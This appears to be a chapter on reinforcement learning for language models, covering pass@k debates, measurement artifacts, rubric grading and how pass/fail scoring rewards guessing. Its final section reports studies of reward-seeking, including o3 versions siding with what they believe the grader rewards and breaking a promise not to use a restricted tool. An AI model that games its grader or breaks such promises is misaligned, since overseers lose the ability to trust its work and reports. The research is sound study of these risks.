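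Reinforcement learning has also grown from a small last step into the largest part of training for some models. Lambert compares it with pretraining in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) multiplied by the hours they run. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1. It took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, and an estimated four times as many for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in computation, because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing rollouts.

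Beam's training used over 100 million rollouts, and people can judge only a small fraction of that many. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two video clips. At that speed, judging every rollout would take roughly 80,000 to 140,000 hours, and people need much longer than a few seconds to read a long agent episode. Human preferences can still guide training at this scale through a reward model, but most of the direct feedback has to come from programs and other models.

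### Does training on checks add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether all this reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

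where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When two of eight solutions to the cosine problem are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

A model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. Suppose training changes the success rates on two problems like this:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
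| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the original model does better with 14 or more attempts because it sometimes solves problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with answer checks scored higher than the models they started from at small k, but lower at large k. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

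A base model could catch up by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

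The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with checks makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, imitating a stronger teacher let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

**Longer training.** One reply is that the runs were too short or reinforced the wrong things. Tu and colleagues summarize ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer, limited its drift with a KL penalty and periodically reset the training. The project reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model didn't, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model had done worst. Another project found that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that are already probable, and that giving extra reward to improbable correct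 ones helped a model prove more theorems when it had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for presenting training problems in a planned order.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning are right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. When Yue and colleagues tested the same trained model on AIME 2024 by its answers alone, it started nearly 30% ahead but fell behind as k increased. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the result. The stricter measure depends on accurate judgments of more reasoning than anyone could check by hand.

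The two sides also disagree about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. But then the boundary of a model's ability depends on the number chosen. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raised the rate to 5%, the chance would be 96%, and the improvement could easily look like a new ability.

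Greater reliability can also make new tasks possible. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time without having learned any new steps.

### The dispute over agents

Multi-step tasks are therefore a good place to look for new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k with a second limit, T, on how many times the agent can use its tool. The test includes 100 questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With T = 1, the agent can search only once per attempt, so it never has both results in the same attempt, however many attempts it makes.

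One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, using the same 200 problems. The table gives results for five rounds of searching.

| Model | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | 40.1 |
| Imitation | 73 | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 45.5 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and failed one that the starting model had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on checked episodes expands what an agent can do. The gain was about the same on questions that need two independent searches, where the trained model solved 86 and the starting model 82, but imitation did almost as well there. Both models solved 84 mathematics problems without a tool.

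Five gains and one loss are weak evidence. If each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. Single-attempt accuracy also fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, which is odd because the reward measures it directly. The comparison between the training methods is stronger evidence, since reinforcement learning solved nine of the ten questions that only one method solved. Imitation had narrowed the model to a few ways of searching, which may explain the difference.

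Zhai and colleagues think reinforcement learning gave more weight to search strategies the model already had, especially those that led to good reasoning about the results. Yue and colleagues largely agree with this explanation, but the two groups differ on whether to call the outcome a new ability.

### Gains that shrink on inspection

Some reported improvements come partly from how researchers measured them. If a trained model gets several attempts per problem and its baseline gets one, the extra attempts give the trained model an advantage. Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same prompts, checker and sampling budget, averaging scores over 32 single attempts per problem. One small model's AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, and another's from 39.3% to 31.5%.

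Other models scored about the same overall when retested. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. The ProRL model's scores changed by up to 9 points on single benchmarks, but its average over six rose only from 60.1% to 60.2%. Tu and colleagues warn that the changes also reflect different prompts and test versions, and that the random seed and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by 3–5 points.

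Contamination, meaning test problems in a model's training data, is harder to correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening text. When Tu and colleagues gave it the first 80% of each problem, it reached the right answer for 58% of MATH-500 but for none of AIME 2025, which came out after the model. AIME problems are harder, which probably explains part of the gap.

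Random rewards are the most striking case, because they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B much of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. They describe three competing explanations:

- GRPO's limit on changes in probability favours responses the model already finds likely, and this model often reasons well by writing code.
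- The model had memorized many of the test problems.
- The effect depends on the strength of the starting model, since it also appears in some strong models from other families.

Part of the gain may come from format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), putting questions into Qwen's official chat format made the base model perform much worse, so training could easily recover the lost performance. The instruction-trained version, already trained on that format, gained very little from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench but no sign of memorization there. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which also suggests that the model was learning how to present its answers.

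*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much improvement comes from what the model could already do with the prompt. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement they produce must come from that existing ability. A developer could train one copy of the model with random rewards and another with rewards from the check, and attribute only the difference in improvement to the check.

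AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. The models can't have memorized such a proof, because none existed. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from pretraining, imitation, reinforcement learning or the amount of searching the models did. A suitable baseline has also become hard to find. Lambert doubts that any base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists, since developers now add written reasoning to the training that comes before reinforcement learning.

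### Rubrics for tasks that no program can check

Many tasks have no reference answer, and a preference label gives only an overall verdict. A rubric is a middle form. It lists criteria for a good response, a judge model decides how well the response meets each one, and the trainer adds up the points. A rubric for a letter of condolence might ask whether the letter:

- names the person who died
- mentions something particular about them
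- avoids advice
- stays under 200 words

A letter that meets three of the four criteria scores 0.75. The rubric grades each letter separately, as an answer check does, so the score is meaningful without a comparison to another letter. Most of the grading depends on judgment, as a preference does, although a program could count the words. The separate criteria also show why a letter lost points, which neither an answer check nor a preference label does.

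Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended work. *SciLENS* (2026) used them to train an agent that searches scientific literature and writes up the evidence. Over 1,200 training steps, the agent's combined reward rose steeply and then levelled off near 80. Tool calls started at about 48 per episode, fell early in training, rose as the agent explored more, and then fell again. This shows that rubric scores can support a long and stable run. The rising reward is weak evidence that the reports got better, because training is designed to raise the reward whether or not the rubric is good.

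A letter can meet all four criteria above and still sound like a form with the blanks filled in. If the policy starts producing such letters, training will reinforce them, as it does other outputs that exploit an error in a check. Adding a criterion for sincerity would help only if the judge could recognize sincerity.

Judges can also be unstable. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the options or moving the instructions, can shift results by as much as the improvements papers report. They recommend scoring the same responses with several versions of the judge's prompt and publishing the spread. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues warn, a gain may only reflect one judge's preferences.

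Aggarwal and colleagues question whether the criteria need to be written down. They regard rubrics as a special case of a judge that reasons before it compares responses, since such a judge can work out suitable criteria for each task. Their trained judge provided better rewards than larger models that were only prompted to judge, including the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Written criteria still have the advantage that a doctor or lawyer can read them and object to any of them.

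### Why pass/fail scoring rewards guessing

An ordinary answer check gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, 0, so a policy with a 5% chance of being right earns more reward on average by guessing. Suppose two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two admit uncertainty. GRPO gives the other six the same advantage, −0.58, so training discourages admitting uncertainty as strongly as answering wrongly.

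Tu and colleagues looked for this effect on factual questions. The table shows accuracy only on questions that every model in a group attempted, and the two groups answered different sets of questions.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| Qwen 14B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% |
| Qwen 14B trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
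| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The reasoning models attempted far more questions. The Qwen models did not become more accurate, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate and its gap narrowed, but its accuracy on the questions it newly attempted was modest.

These results are consistent with the argument about guessing but don't prove it. Imitation alone produced nearly all of Qwen's drop, although Qwen may have picked up the habit from R1, which DeepSeek had trained with checks. Tu and colleagues note that training on preferences or long reasoning examples can have similar effects.

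The simplest correction is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering pays only if the chance of being right is above

L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. With a penalty of 1, the eight responses above get advantages of +1.51 if right, +0.30 if uncertain and −0.90 if wrong. Training on this problem then favours admitting uncertainty over guessing, but still favours a right answer most.

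Too large a penalty could teach the policy to give up on hard problems. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. Tu and colleagues suggest combining separate rewards for correctness, use of evidence and well-judged refusal, but they haven't tested the combination in training. They also want papers to report how many questions each model left unanswered. Without that count, readers can't tell whether a higher score only means that the model has stopped declining to answer.

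### Training dispositions

Developers probably didn't intend to train models to guess. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader habit, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

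The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by changing a model's beliefs:

1. They wrote documents in the style of papers and news articles, stating that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
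3. They asked both copies to write code, and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Pitting the grader against another authority helps rule out that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their responses to other authorities changed much less. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in a late version than in an early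 one.

The measurement also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B to exploit faulty rewards. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 result comes from a single run and may not hold for all training with answer checks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after this kind of training and found no such effect. However, o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, including size and training. Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare answer checks with preferences. A policy trained on a reward model is graded too, and could in principle learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards in the same way.

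Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a run has 10,000 updates in one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are spread evenly across 100 environments, only about 100 can reinforce each local trick, but all 10,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

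An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety it takes. By the same argument, variety also favours every other strategy that works widely, including solving the task properly. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work mainly where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wanted, so variety makes accurate checks more important.

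Developers can also train good dispositions deliberately. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, designed to train traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, improved results on a range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. After about 51,000 rollouts, GPT-OSS-20B improved on new kinds of scenario and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Two newer models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attributed to the quality of their data and to the models having less room to improve.

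Such tests can't fully separate a good disposition from reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward may keep its promises only when it believes that someone is grading its honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking at several points during training by changing what the model believes its grader wants.
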